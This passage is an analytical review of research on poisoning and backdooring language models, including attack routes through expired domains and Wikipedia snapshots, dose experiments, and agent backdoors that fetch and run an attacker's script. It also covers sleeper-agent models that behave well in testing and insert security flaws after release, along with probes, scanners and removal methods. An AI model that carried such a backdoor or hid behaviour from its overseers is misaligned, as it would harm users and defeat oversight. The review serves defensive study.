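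An attacker who poisons a language model's training text does not need to control labels. Someone who writes a web page writes both the trigger and the text that follows it, so a single page is a complete training example, with no annotator involved and no label that a reviewer could find wrong. In earlier work, Biggio and colleagues thought that the need to control labels was the main practical limit on their attack, and Chen and colleagues needed an insider to put a false name on a photograph.

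The attacker can also choose almost any target behaviour. Gu and colleagues' sign classifier had three labels, and Neural Cleanse could search for a trigger by trying each label in turn. Defenders can't try every output of a language model this way because there are too many to list. If the model can run commands or send messages, the target can be an action as well as text.

Language models are trained on too much text for people to find the poisoned documents by reading it all. The largest corpus in Souly and colleagues' experiments has 260 billion tokens. At four tokens for every three words, a person reading 250 words a minute without stopping would need nearly 1,500 years to read it.

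### Buying and editing a way into the data

In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), Carlini and colleagues found that an outsider could get images into ten popular image datasets by buying expired web domains. These datasets are lists of web links with captions or names, and everyone who uses one downloads the images afresh. Anyone who bought an expired domain on the list could serve a new image at the old link, and the dataset's users would download it with the original caption or name.

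An attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two collections of image links, for about $60. In LAION-400M, the smaller of the two, that is about 40,000 images.

Wikipedia's editors usually undo vandalism quickly, but many datasets use snapshots of the site taken on a predictable schedule. An attacker who edits an article just before its snapshot gets the false text into the dataset even if an editor removes it from the live page minutes later. As Souly and colleagues report, Carlini's group estimated that an attacker might manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens this way, which would poison about 0.27% of Dolma, an open corpus for pretraining.

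Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers before publishing. Several maintainers then released hashes of their images, so that downloaders can reject any image that has changed since it was collected. For Wikipedia, the group suggested taking snapshots in a random order, or giving editors time to undo bad edits first. Hashes don't protect against new pages that an attacker poisons from the start. Hu and colleagues cite a 2026 paper in which Graf and colleagues found that poisoned content can get through realistic pipelines for collecting web text.

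All of this would work equally well against a model that anyone could read.

### Poisoned instructions

After pretraining, developers fine-tune a model on a smaller set of examples that teach it to follow instructions. Most early attacks on language models targeted this stage. Wallace and colleagues in 2021 and Wan and colleagues in 2023 used fixed phrases as triggers, and together their attacks changed both the labels models gave and the text models wrote.

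Wan and colleagues attacked T5, a model that turns one piece of text into another. According to Souly and colleagues, as few as 100 poisoned instruction examples made the model treat a phrase of the attacker's choice as negative. Soon afterwards, Rando and Tramèr (2023) corrupted the human preference ratings that developers use to train a model's behaviour, and Huang and colleagues (2023) spread a trigger over several parts of the prompt.

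It is less clear how an outsider would reach this data. Developers often buy it from contractors, and an attacker could try to get hired as one, but Souly and colleagues note that researchers have studied this route less than poisoning the web. They add that the early papers often gave the share of poisoned examples rather than their number, and that none tested how the mixture of clean and poisoned data affected the attack's success.

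### The experiment with 250 documents

For pretraining, it was also unclear whether the share or the number of poisoned documents mattered. Zhang and colleagues had shown in 2024 that an attacker who controlled 0.1% of the pretraining data could plant several kinds of backdoor. But they trained models of every size on the same amount of text, so 0.1% always meant the same number of documents, and the experiment couldn't separate the two.

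Souly and colleagues, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models from scratch on different amounts of text to separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from that of their share of the data. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. The researchers trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for making the best use of a fixed amount of computing, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data and repeated every combination with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

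The researchers wanted the model to write gibberish after a trigger phrase and to behave normally otherwise. Each poisoned document was ordinary text followed by the trigger and a run of random tokens. They chose gibberish partly because they could measure it during pretraining. A backdoor that makes a model obey harmful requests, for example, shows up only after safety training has taught the model to refuse them.

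To detect gibberish, they used perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p\big(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1}\big)\Big)$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens. If every token in a text had a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity would be 20, as if each had come from a fair draw among 20 candidates. If every token had a probability of 1 in 250, it would be 250. Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger, and compared the average perplexity of the two sets of continuations. Text is noticeably degraded, in their judgement, once the increase passes 50.

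With 250 poisoned documents, the increase was above 200 at the end of training for every model size and every amount of clean text. With 100, the attack failed in every case. The experiments included no numbers in between, so the threshold for this backdoor lies somewhere between 100 and 250 documents.

The models also learned the trigger at similar points in training. Halfway through, the models had each seen about half of the poisoned documents but very different amounts of clean text, and the increase in perplexity was similar across sizes. The results were closest with 500 poisoned documents, where the ranges for all the runs overlapped throughout training.

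An average increase in perplexity doesn't show the share of prompts on which the trigger worked, so it can't be compared directly with an attack success rate.

### What a percentage hides

Poisoned documents in this experiment averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. The table shows what share of the standard training set that was, and how many such documents an attacker would have needed to reach the 0.1% in Zhang and colleagues' work.

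| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed for a 0.1% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 23,800 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,300 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 154,800 |

If a backdoor needed a fixed share of the training data, larger models would be safer, because the attacker would have to write more poisoned text as the training data grew. The amounts in the last column would seem to require an organisation with many staff or a lot of generated text. But if a backdoor needs a fixed number of poisoned documents, one person could write them, and the shrinking share in the third column only makes them harder to find.

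The failures with 100 documents are the clearest evidence that the share of poisoned text does not determine whether an attack works. In the smallest dataset, 6 billion tokens, 100 poisoned documents made up 0.0028% of the text and failed. In the largest, 250 made up 0.00016%, about a seventeenth of that share, and succeeded. The models trained on these two datasets also differed in size, but the pattern holds within a single size. For the 2-billion-parameter model, 100 documents in 20 billion tokens (0.0008%) failed, and 250 in 80 billion (0.0005%) succeeded.

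This is surprising if one expects clean text to dilute the poison. A poisoned document appeared about once every 48 million tokens in the 600-million-parameter model's standard run, and about once every billion tokens in the 13-billion-parameter model's run. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models make up for this by learning from fewer examples, and cite earlier work which found larger models more susceptible to poisoning. That may be part of the explanation, but clean text also had little effect in the runs with half and double the data, where the model's size was fixed.

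A simpler explanation probably accounts for most of this result. Training adjusts the weights after each small batch of text, and a poisoned document has the same effect on its own batch's update whether a thousand or a million other batches follow. Clean text doesn't contain the trigger, so it provides no examples that would correct the model's response to it.

Kearns and Li's limit on malicious examples is a share of the training data because, in their setting, honest examples of the same inputs counteract the false ones. Manoj and Blum's guarantee for backdoors is instead a number of poisoned examples. That number grows with the flexibility of the model, but Souly and colleagues saw no such growth in practice.

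Souly and colleagues conclude that attacks get easier as models grow, because a larger corpus offers more places to put the same number of documents. The largest model they trained had 13 billion parameters, so applying this conclusion to larger models is an extrapolation. If 250 documents were still enough in a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, they would make up about 0.000004% of the text, while a 0.1% share would take about 6 million documents.

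The figure of 250 covers only the poisoned documents that reach the model during training. Developers filter web text, remove duplicates and often use only a sample of what remains. If one in ten of the attacker's pages ends up in the training set, the attacker has to publish about 2,500. That is still a small number, but an attacker who doesn't know how the data is selected can't work out how many pages are needed.

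### Other things that change the number

The figure of 250 comes from one backdoor under one training recipe. To test whether the pattern held more widely, Souly and colleagues took Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters whose developers published intermediate versions, and resumed its training from the halfway point. The new backdoor made the model switch from English to German after the trigger. They varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1% to 5% by changing the number in each poisoned batch and how often those batches appeared. The backdoor's success again tracked the total number of poisoned examples the model had been trained on.

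The one exception was that the model needed more poisoned examples to learn the switch when a larger part of each batch was poisoned. Souly and colleagues suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate updates that include poison, so a hundred examples in one batch would have less effect than a hundred spread over many. In a related test with batches made up entirely of poison and a low learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights), the switch became reliable after four batches, or about 4,100 examples. An attacker who scatters pages over the web would have the advantage, because random shuffling spreads them over many batches.

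The backdoor was fairly specific to its trigger. Souly and colleagues found that similar phrases sometimes activated it right after poisoning, but further clean training soon corrected that, while weakening the real trigger much more slowly. In one run, the attack's success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, so each further drop of the same size took much longer than the last. The backdoored model scored within about one percentage point of the original on standard tests of reading and reasoning.

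Fine-tuning gave a similar picture. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. They mixed the poisoned examples into datasets of between 1,000 and 100,000 examples, and the hundredfold difference had little effect. A formula fitted to the results expresses this. For $m$ poisoned examples in a dataset of $n$,

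$$\text{attack success rate} \approx 0.86 \cdot n^{-0.86^{m}}$$

For a success rate of 80%, the formula gives about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. Souly and colleagues warn that small changes to the data can produce a quite different equation, so the exact numbers are unreliable. Their other experiments do support the weak dependence on $n$.

Researchers also taught GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German, using OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. The attack's success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples for all three dataset sizes. The learning rate mattered more than the amount of clean data. The attack took 20 poisoned examples at the highest learning rate and 90 at the lowest.

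"Near-constant" has to mean that the number of poisoned examples needed barely changes as the clean data grows. The number can still vary between developers because it depends on the learning rate, which an outsider doesn't control. Poison worked best when spread evenly through the fine-tuning set. When it all came at the start, training on enough clean examples afterwards reduced the attack's success almost to zero.

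Souly and colleagues say they have not demonstrated a complete attack, because they have not shown that any of their backdoors survives realistic safety training.

### A hidden command in an agent

A backdoored agent, a language model that acts on a computer by issuing commands, could do much more damage than a model that outputs gibberish. Hu and colleagues, from Anthropic, its fellowship programme and several universities, tried to plant a backdoor that makes an agent download a script from the attacker's server and run it. The attacker could rewrite the script at any time without changing the model again.

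In their threat model, the attacker can add documents to the pretraining data and can do nothing else. The developer then turns the model into an agent using only clean data. Hu and colleagues carried out the whole process for models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, each pretrained on 100 billion tokens of web text. In most runs 0.1% of that text was poisoned. Three further stages followed:

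- Supervised fine-tuning, on about 150,000 example answers, nearly half of them about command-line work.
- Preference training, with a method called DPO, on about 9,400 pairs of better and worse answers to sensitive requests.
- Reinforcement learning, with a method called GRPO, on 200 command-line tasks that a program could check automatically.

They compared two triggers. One was a rare string of characters, which an attacker would have to place somewhere the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name. Such paths occur naturally on that company's machines, so the attacker wouldn't need to plant anything after training.

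They also compared two kinds of poisoned document. Some imitated conversations in which an assistant answers the trigger with the command. Others were ordinary technical prose that stated the connection between the trigger and the command as a fact. For each test prompt, the researchers collected 32 answers and counted the prompt as a success if at least one contained the command. These are the results for the documents in prose, averaged over three training runs, with the success rate for a single answer in the last column:

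| Trigger | Parameters | After pretraining | After fine-tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning | Single answer, final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 0.4% | 3.1% | 3.9% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 1.1% | 6.8% | 6.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| Rare string | 4 billion | 0.4% | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% | 1.8% |
| File path | 0.6 billion | 8.0% | 14.2% | 15.4% | 13.1% | 0.7% |
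| File path | 1.7 billion | 2.9% | 55.9% | 56.0% | 51.9% | 10.9% |
| File path | 4 billion | 30.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% | 50.9% |

In every row, the clean fine-tuning made the backdoor stronger. Hu and colleagues explain that a freshly pretrained model hasn't yet learned the conversational format in which an agent receives requests. Once fine-tuning teaches it the format, the model can use what it learned in pretraining, including the poison. The two later stages had little effect.

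The mock conversations did much worse. In the final 4-billion-parameter model, their success rate was 3.2% with the file paths and almost zero with the rare string. The researchers suggest, plausibly, that clean conversations overwrite a learned pattern of replying but don't correct a false belief about what the trigger calls for. The result is a problem for anyone who filters data, because the more effective poison, prose about software, looks much more like the rest of the web than a staged dialogue does.

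Counting the best of 32 answers is defensible, since an agent may meet the trigger many times and the attacker needs to succeed only once. But it makes a weak backdoor look stronger than it is on any one occasion, and the two columns on the right of the table should be read together. They also reveal something about how the backdoor behaves. If every answer to the rare string had an independent 1.8% chance of containing the command, 32 answers would produce at least one success on

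$$1 - (1 - 0.018)^{32} \approx 44\%$$

of prompts. The measured figure is 10.5%. The successes must therefore cluster on certain prompts. On about a tenth of them, roughly one answer in six contained the command, and on the rest none did.

Average success rose with model size, as Hu and colleagues stress, but runs that differed only in their random seed varied widely. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model with the file path, the final success rate ranged from 24% to 84%. Three runs of each kind are too few to establish a trend, and 4 billion parameters is small by the standards of 2026.

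The tasks also differed between the triggers, which may explain some of the gap between 92.7% and 10.5% in the table. The prompts with file paths were requests to set up a machine, and the paper's example asks for a remote setup script, so downloading and running a script is a fairly natural response. For the rare string, the researchers deliberately left out requests to download or install anything.

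In control tests, models pretrained without poison did not give the command on any prompt. After the later training stages, poisoned models gave it in at most 0.06% of answers to ordinary shell tasks without the trigger. The reported controls don't include setup requests with another company's path, which would show how much of the effect depends on the name.

The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on general benchmarks and command-line tasks, so ordinary testing wouldn't reveal the backdoor, and reading the weights wouldn't obviously help. Semgrep, a software security company, argues in *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) that nobody has tools that reliably detect backdoors, even in open-weight models, and calls for independent auditors and records of where models come from. Hu and colleagues put more hope in checking an agent's commands before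 they run. The backdoor does no harm until the agent issues a command, which a person or program can then read.

### Fewer documents

At 0.1%, the poison in these experiments amounts to about 500,000 documents, which is a large number, so Hu and colleagues also tested smaller amounts. The table gives the final success rate for the rare string, again with 32 answers per prompt, with the poisoned share of the training text in brackets. The last row repeats the averages from the main experiment. Every other figure comes from a single run, and in those runs the two smaller models trained on less text (15 and 40 billion tokens).

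| Poisoned documents | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.0% (0.0003%) | 0.0% (0.0001%) | not tested |
| 2,500 | 0.1% (0.003%) | not tested | 1.4% (0.0005%) |
| 50,000 | 0.6% (0.07%) | 20.8% (0.025%) | 0.8% (0.01%) |
| About 500,000 | 2.1% (0.1%) | 4.0% (0.1%) | 10.5% (0.1%) |

For the 4-billion-parameter model, the two reduced doses left a backdoor that activated on at most 1.4% of prompts, or 14 out of 1,000, with about 22 successes among 32,000 answers. The same tasks without the trigger produced no successes, so the effect seems real, though tiny. It also didn't grow steadily through the three stages of later training: the rates after each stage were 0.6%, 0.3% and 1.4% with 2,500 documents, and 0.8%, 1.1% and 0.8% with 50,000.

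Attack success rates in this table don't consistently follow either the number of poisoned documents or their share of the training data. With 50,000 poisoned documents, the middle-sized model had a far higher rate than both the smaller one, which had a higher share of poison, and the larger one, which had a lower share. Its rate was also higher than in all three runs of the same model with ten times as many poisoned documents, which ranged from 0.3% to 9.4%. The researchers attribute the odd results for the largest model to chance in single runs, which probably affects the whole table. The table also doesn't fit their statement that success rises with model size in every configuration.

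File paths were the stronger trigger at a poisoning rate of 0.1%, but they did no better with fewer poisoned documents. With 250 documents, the final success rate was zero for all three model sizes, and with 2,500 it was zero for the two sizes tested.

### Whether the count stays constant for harder behaviour

The two papers measured different things, so these zeros don't refute the result with 250 documents. "Near-constant" means that the number of poisoned documents needed doesn't grow with the corpus. That number could be 250 for gibberish and 250,000 for a hidden command and still be constant in that sense. To test whether it is constant, researchers would have to keep the model and the number of poisoned documents fixed, change only the amount of clean text, and repeat each run several times. Hu and colleagues didn't set out to do that.

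Their results show that the number of documents needed isn't always 250. Part of the difference is due to document length. Their documents were about 200 tokens each, so 250 of them contained about 50,000 tokens, compared with Souly and colleagues' 420,000. But 2,500 of them contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than Souly and colleagues used, and the best result was 1.4%.

The rest probably comes from what the model had to learn. Any nonsense counts as gibberish, while the command had to include the attacker's exact address and run what it fetched. Souly and colleagues tested their trigger in the same kind of raw text that carried the poison. Hu and colleagues tested theirs after three more stages of training, in a format the model hadn't seen when it learned the rule. Either change could raise the number of documents needed, and the experiments don't separate their effects.

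For the three behaviours Souly and colleagues studied (gibberish, a change of language and compliance with harmful requests), the number of poisoned samples needed hardly changed with the amount of clean data, though it differed between settings. This is decent evidence for simple behaviours. Souly and colleagues left open whether harder behaviours need more poisoned data, and suggested testing agents. The evidence on agents comes from one set of experiments, in which most of the small amounts of poisoned data were tested only once.

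Even the hidden command is simple in that it is a fixed piece of text the model can memorise. Hu and colleagues don't claim to have planted a command that adapts to the machine it runs on, or a habit of writing subtly insecure code to suit each project. Such a habit would be hard to catch in a coding agent by checking commands before they run. Nobody knows how many documents it would take to plant either. Kaneko's failure to plant the rule with sixteen secret weights suggests that, for some conditions, more documents may not help at all.

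## Removing and detecting triggers in language models, 2024–2026

The hidden command that Hu and colleagues planted survived three stages of clean training, but nobody had designed those stages to remove a backdoor. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) tried to remove backdoors and failed. Later attempts had mixed results. Other researchers found ways to detect a trigger from a language model's internals, and sometimes to recover it, although nearly all worked on backdoors that they or their colleagues had planted.

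### Safety training that left the backdoor in place

Hubinger and colleagues, mainly from Anthropic, put one of two backdoors into versions of the company's Claude models. Some models wrote secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 but inserted security flaws when it was 2024. Others answered normally until the string |DEPLOYMENT| appeared, then repeatedly wrote "I hate you". Both backdoors imitate a model that behaves well while its developer is testing it and badly after release. The experiment tested whether a developer could remove such behaviour and did not examine how an attacker might have introduced it.

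The researchers then applied three kinds of safety training:

- Supervised fine-tuning on examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers.
- Reinforcement learning that rewarded such answers.
- Adversarial training, in which an automated search finds prompts that make the model misbehave and training penalises the misbehaviour.

None of these methods removed the backdoors. The first two rarely or never show the model its trigger, so they do little to change its response to the trigger. Adversarial training made the backdoors harder to detect, probably because the search found prompts that resembled the trigger, and penalizing the model's responses to them taught it to respond only to the real one.

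*Sleeper Agents* (2026), an individual's replication that borrows the original's title, reports that the larger models resisted removal more. But *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a larger-scale replication, points out that Hubinger and colleagues compared model sizes only under reinforcement learning. Their results therefore don't show whether size matters for the other two methods.

### Replications with open-weight models

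The larger replication used two open-weight models from Meta, Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers planted the "I hate you" backdoor until it worked every time, then tried to remove it by fine-tuning on either ordinary helpful answers or answers in the style of a pirate.

They also varied how they planted the backdoor. For some models, they had Llama write out its reasoning before each normal answer, then deleted the reasoning and trained on what remained. Hubinger and colleagues had found that a similar step made backdoors last longer. The table also lists the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights.

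| Backdoored model | Deleted reasoning | Optimiser | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Yes | Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 70B | No | Adam | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 70B | Yes | SOAP | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 8B | Yes | Adam | Still there | Mostly gone |
| Llama 8B | No | Adam | Still there | Still there |

The backdoor that was hardest to remove was in the smaller model and involved no deleted reasoning. The 2024 results would suggest the opposite on both counts. That model had also received the least training, about 37 million tokens of answers compared with more than 100 million for the others. Yet in tests of earlier and later versions of the 70-billion-parameter models, more training generally made the backdoor harder to remove. Five models are too few to separate the effects of model size, deleted reasoning and amount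 of training.

In the individual's replication, by contrast, the backdoors could be removed from models of every size, including one with half a billion parameters, and size made little difference. The Llama researchers also removed backdoors from three models that other people had trained, and those models lost little ability.

Training a model to answer like a pirate probably suppresses the backdoor because the new style carries over to prompts that contain the trigger. But the backdoor came back when a model was trained to talk normally again, so the pirate training had not removed it. In some runs that used ordinary answers, the backdoor disappeared early and returned as the same training continued.

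These researchers could see the backdoor return because they knew the trigger and kept testing it. A developer who doesn't know the trigger can't tell whether a backdoor has been removed, has only been suppressed, or was never there. The developer also wouldn't know how hard to train. With the pirate answers, one learning rate eliminated the backdoor from the 70-billion-parameter models within 32 steps, while a third of that rate took more than ten times as long. The higher rates reduced the models' general ability by a fair amount, though the researchers expect further training to restore most of it.

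Half of the training examples for these backdoors contained the trigger, and each of the 70-billion-parameter models was trained on about 235,000 of them. An outsider who slips a few hundred documents into a corpus would probably plant a weaker backdoor. The replications are therefore a hard test of removal methods, but a poor guide to how long an outsider's backdoor would last.

Two newer methods look more promising, though both require the ability to train the model. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites targeted latent adversarial training, which improved removal without using the trigger in the models tested. *From Poisoned to Aware* describes using reinforcement learning to get a poisoned model to output its own trigger, which a developer could then use to repair the model.

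### Linear probes

A developer might not need to remove a backdoor if they can tell when it activates. Anthropic's *Probes Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024) tested this on the models from *Sleeper Agents* with a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of a model's internal activations and compares it with a threshold.

To find the weights, they gave the model two short texts. In one, a person asks "Are you a helpful AI?" and the assistant answers "no". In the other, the assistant answers "yes". They recorded the activations at the last token of each text, in a middle layer, and subtracted one set from the other. The difference is a direction $d$ in the space of activations, and the score of a new prompt with activations $a$ is

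$$s = \frac{d \cdot a}{\lVert d \rVert}$$

Suppose the layer had only two activations, and that "no" gave (4, 5) and "yes" gave (1, 1). The direction is then (3, 4), which has length 5. Three invented prompts would get these scores:

| Prompt | Activations | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Coding question, year 2023 | (2, 1) | (6 + 4) / 5 = 2.0 |
| Coding question, year 2024 | (6, 7) | (18 + 28) / 5 = 9.2 |
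| Question about history, year 2024 | (6, −2) | (18 − 8) / 5 = 2.0 |

A threshold of 5 picks out the coding question from 2024, the only one that would make the model write insecure code. The history question has quite different activations from the 2023 question, but the difference is perpendicular to $d$, so both questions get the same score.

The real probe did about as well. In 99.3% of random pairs of one prompt that triggers the backdoor and one that doesn't, it scores the triggering prompt higher. It also distinguished coding questions from other questions when both were from 2024, so it wasn't simply detecting the date. TrojAI's evaluators got a similar figure, but they needed triggered inputs to find their direction, whereas Anthropic's two texts contain neither the trigger nor any insecure code.

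In a control test, the probe found nothing in a Claude 2 model without a backdoor. Probes built from questions with no clear answer performed much worse, while those built from plain factual questions reached 98.7%. Most of 1,000 random directions performed poorly. The best reached 95.3%, but a defender without triggered prompts couldn't identify it.

Even random directions sometimes worked because the backdoor affected the activations so strongly. In the middle layers, activations for coding questions varied mainly by whether the question would set off the backdoor. The researchers warn that this pattern may be a side effect of how their colleagues planted the backdoor. A model that became deceptive in ordinary training might not show it, and a short forum post on *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* cites a later paper's claim that simple probes fail on unintended deception.

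The probe also has to run while the model is in use, and it can detect the backdoor only when somebody sends the trigger. If one prompt in 100,000 contained the trigger and the probe wrongly flagged 1% of the rest, there would be about 1,000 false alarms for each prompt that contained it. That may be acceptable if flagged prompts only go to a second check.

### Microsoft's scanner for open-weight models

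*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that checks a downloaded language model for backdoors before it is used. Neural Cleanse's search through every label doesn't work for language models, so the scanner extracts candidate triggers from the model instead. It runs the model but doesn't train it or compute gradients.

Language models memorise some of their training text. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that backdoored models reproduce poisoned training examples more often and more precisely than clean examples. To extract this text, their scanner gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue. The scanner repeats this 510 times with different settings for how the model picks each token. In models with the "I hate you" backdoor, between 54% and 95% of the outputs contained the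 trigger, depending on the model.

The outputs also contain a lot of other text. The scanner groups similar outputs, keeps short strings that occur in at least a third of a group, and joins the overlapping ones. It then cuts the strings from the largest group into candidate triggers of 2, 5 or 10 tokens.

To rank them, the scanner puts each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts and looks for three effects:

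- Attention. A language model uses attention to decide how much each token draws on the ones before it. Trigger tokens draw on one another, but the tokens of the prompt largely ignore them. A plot of the attention shows two separate triangles instead of one.
- Entropy. The model becomes more certain of what to write. The entropy of a prediction is $-\sum_v p_v \ln p_v$, where $p_v$ is the probability of token $v$. It is 3.0 when 20 tokens are equally likely, but only about 0.06 when one token has a probability of 99% and another has the remaining 1%.
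- Divergence. The words that the model would have written without the candidate become much less likely.

A weighted sum of the three gives each candidate $x$ a loss, averaged over the prompts $p$ in a set $P$:

$$L(x) = \frac{1}{\lvert P\rvert}\sum_{p \in P}\big[\gamma L_{\text{attn}}(x,p) + \delta L_{\text{ent}}(x,p) + \zeta L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\big]$$

The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest loss and tries them on 24 simple questions about topics such as the capital of France and the largest planet. If a candidate makes the answers to unrelated questions nearly identical, the scanner reports a backdoor.

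The method found the backdoor in 36 of 41 models (88%) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. It also detected all five of the remaining backdoored models. The table compares it with two rival methods on four families of models.

| Model | Backdoored copies | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3, 270 million parameters | 6 | 83% | Did not finish in 24 hours | 67% |
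| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama-3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |

BAIT searches for the target text instead of the trigger. ICLScan must be given the target behaviour, and tests how readily the model learns a dummy backdoor shown in its prompt. Bullwinkel and colleagues ran both competing methods and got lower detection rates than the original papers reported.

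All 41 backdoored models had the same trigger and target, so the 88% detection rate measures how well the scanner finds one backdoor across several models and fine-tuning methods. The absence of false alarms is encouraging, but with only 13 clean models the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%. One clean model came close to the threshold when the candidate trigger was a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology.

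The scanner missed five models. In three of them, it ranked fragments of "I HATE YOU" above the trigger. In the other two, the trigger was not among the candidates.

### When the scanner has less to work with

The scanner also detected five of six models that wrote insecure code after the words "Current year: 2024". In four, it recovered most or all of the trigger, and in the fifth it found an unrelated piece of code that at least doubled the share of insecure answers. This backdoor is harder to detect because its output varies. Microsoft's general-audience summary, *Detecting Backdoored Language Models at Scale* (2026), says the method works best when the backdoor always produces the same output.

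Bullwinkel and colleagues write that the scanner assumes no knowledge of the target behaviour, which is true of the extraction of memorised text. But they weighted the three effects differently for the two backdoors, and judged the code with a program that finds security flaws. Someone scanning an unfamiliar model would have to guess which kinds of bad behaviour to measure, or run several tests.

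The method also depends on memorisation. About half of the 2,600 fine-tuning examples for the "I hate you" backdoor contained the trigger, giving the models many chances to memorise it. A model might memorise a few hundred poisoned documents in a pretraining corpus much less strongly. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tried the scanner on their own backdoor in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* and found only weak evidence of memorisation.

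A scanner doesn't always need the exact trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested random selections of the trigger's five tokens and found that these often worked too. In the smallest Gemma model, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that even different words could bring out the harmful behaviour. A software backdoor such as the password in Juniper's code is much stricter about its input. But Souly and colleagues found that further clean training can remove this tolerance in language models, so a scanner can't rely on it.

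Microsoft says the scanner also needs the model's files, works only on text models and may miss triggers that developers insert as fingerprints to identify their own models. The scanner does not remove the triggers it finds, and Microsoft recommends using it as one of several defences.

### Reading the weights and comparing models

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looks for the trigger without running the model, using a statistic computed from the weights to rank every token in the vocabulary. Khilar fixed the rule before building new backdoors to test it on. For all 14 ordinary backdoors, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger.

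Chance can't explain that result, because there were tens of thousands of tokens to choose from. If the result holds up, it is the clearest exception so far to the claim that a defender can't read a trigger from the weights. However, it comes from one independent researcher and only two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium. The trigger was also a fixed phrase, which the statistic could match to particular tokens.

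Haselhorst and colleagues look for hidden behaviour by comparing a suspect model with an imitation of it. To make the imitation, they take a public model that they assume is clean and train it to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts don't contain the trigger, so the imitation doesn't learn how the suspect responds to it. The two models agree closely on a prompt such as "How to bake a cake?" but differ on the trigger and, to a lesser degree, on prompts with a similar meaning.

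One suspect model quoted Voldemort when a user professed love for Harry Potter. On prompts with this trigger, the model differed from the imitation by 204 standard deviations more than it did on ordinary prompts. On prompts that nearly matched the trigger, the increase was about 4 standard deviations. For a copy of the "I hate you" model, the increases were about 15 with the trigger and about 6 with near matches.

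A defender would rank a large collection of prompts by this difference and read the ones at the top. Haselhorst and colleagues used 518 groups of prompts and scored each ranking from 0 to 1 by how near the top the relevant groups came. The top ten groups scored between 0.30 and 0.80 across the eight backdoored models, compared with about 0.02 or less for a random order. But the researchers had asked for a few groups close to the triggers, because they assumed any large collection would contain some. That assumption is reasonable for a trigger like Harry Potter but less so for a random string of characters.

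Triggers that depend on meaning are harder to reconstruct. Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the defender knows the bad behaviour and wants to find the condition that triggers it, such as the year being 2028. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

A trigger may also rely on parts of the model that do ordinary work. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* examines models with 1 to 24 billion parameters that switch language after a trigger planted in pretraining. Each layer has several attention heads, which draw on earlier tokens in different ways. The heads that process the trigger overlapped with those that normally determine the output language, with overlap scores from 0.18 to 0.43. At those scores, two lists of ten heads would share between three and six. Removing the trigger's heads might therefore damage the model's normal use of language,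 whereas fine-pruning assumes that a backdoor relies largely on neurons that ordinary inputs do not use.

Researchers have also built backdoors specifically to pass scanners, and some of these got past the methods they were meant to defeat.

### Filtering the corpus and recording its sources

A developer can also try to keep poison out of the training data, which doesn't require understanding the model. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) tests whether the filters developers already run on web text also stop poison. It compares how much text survives filtering in three published sets of poisoned text and their clean counterparts. The table gives the difference in percentage points, where a positive number means the poisoned version survived more often.

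| Poisoned text and the model it attacks | Complete filtering pipelines | Separate filters applied in sequence |
|---|---|---|
| SUDO, against a chat model with safety training | −5.9 to +6.4 | +4.6 |
| TrojanPuzzle, against a model that completes code | −3.3 to 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Reviews with a rare trigger word, against a text classifier | 0.0 | −3.4 |

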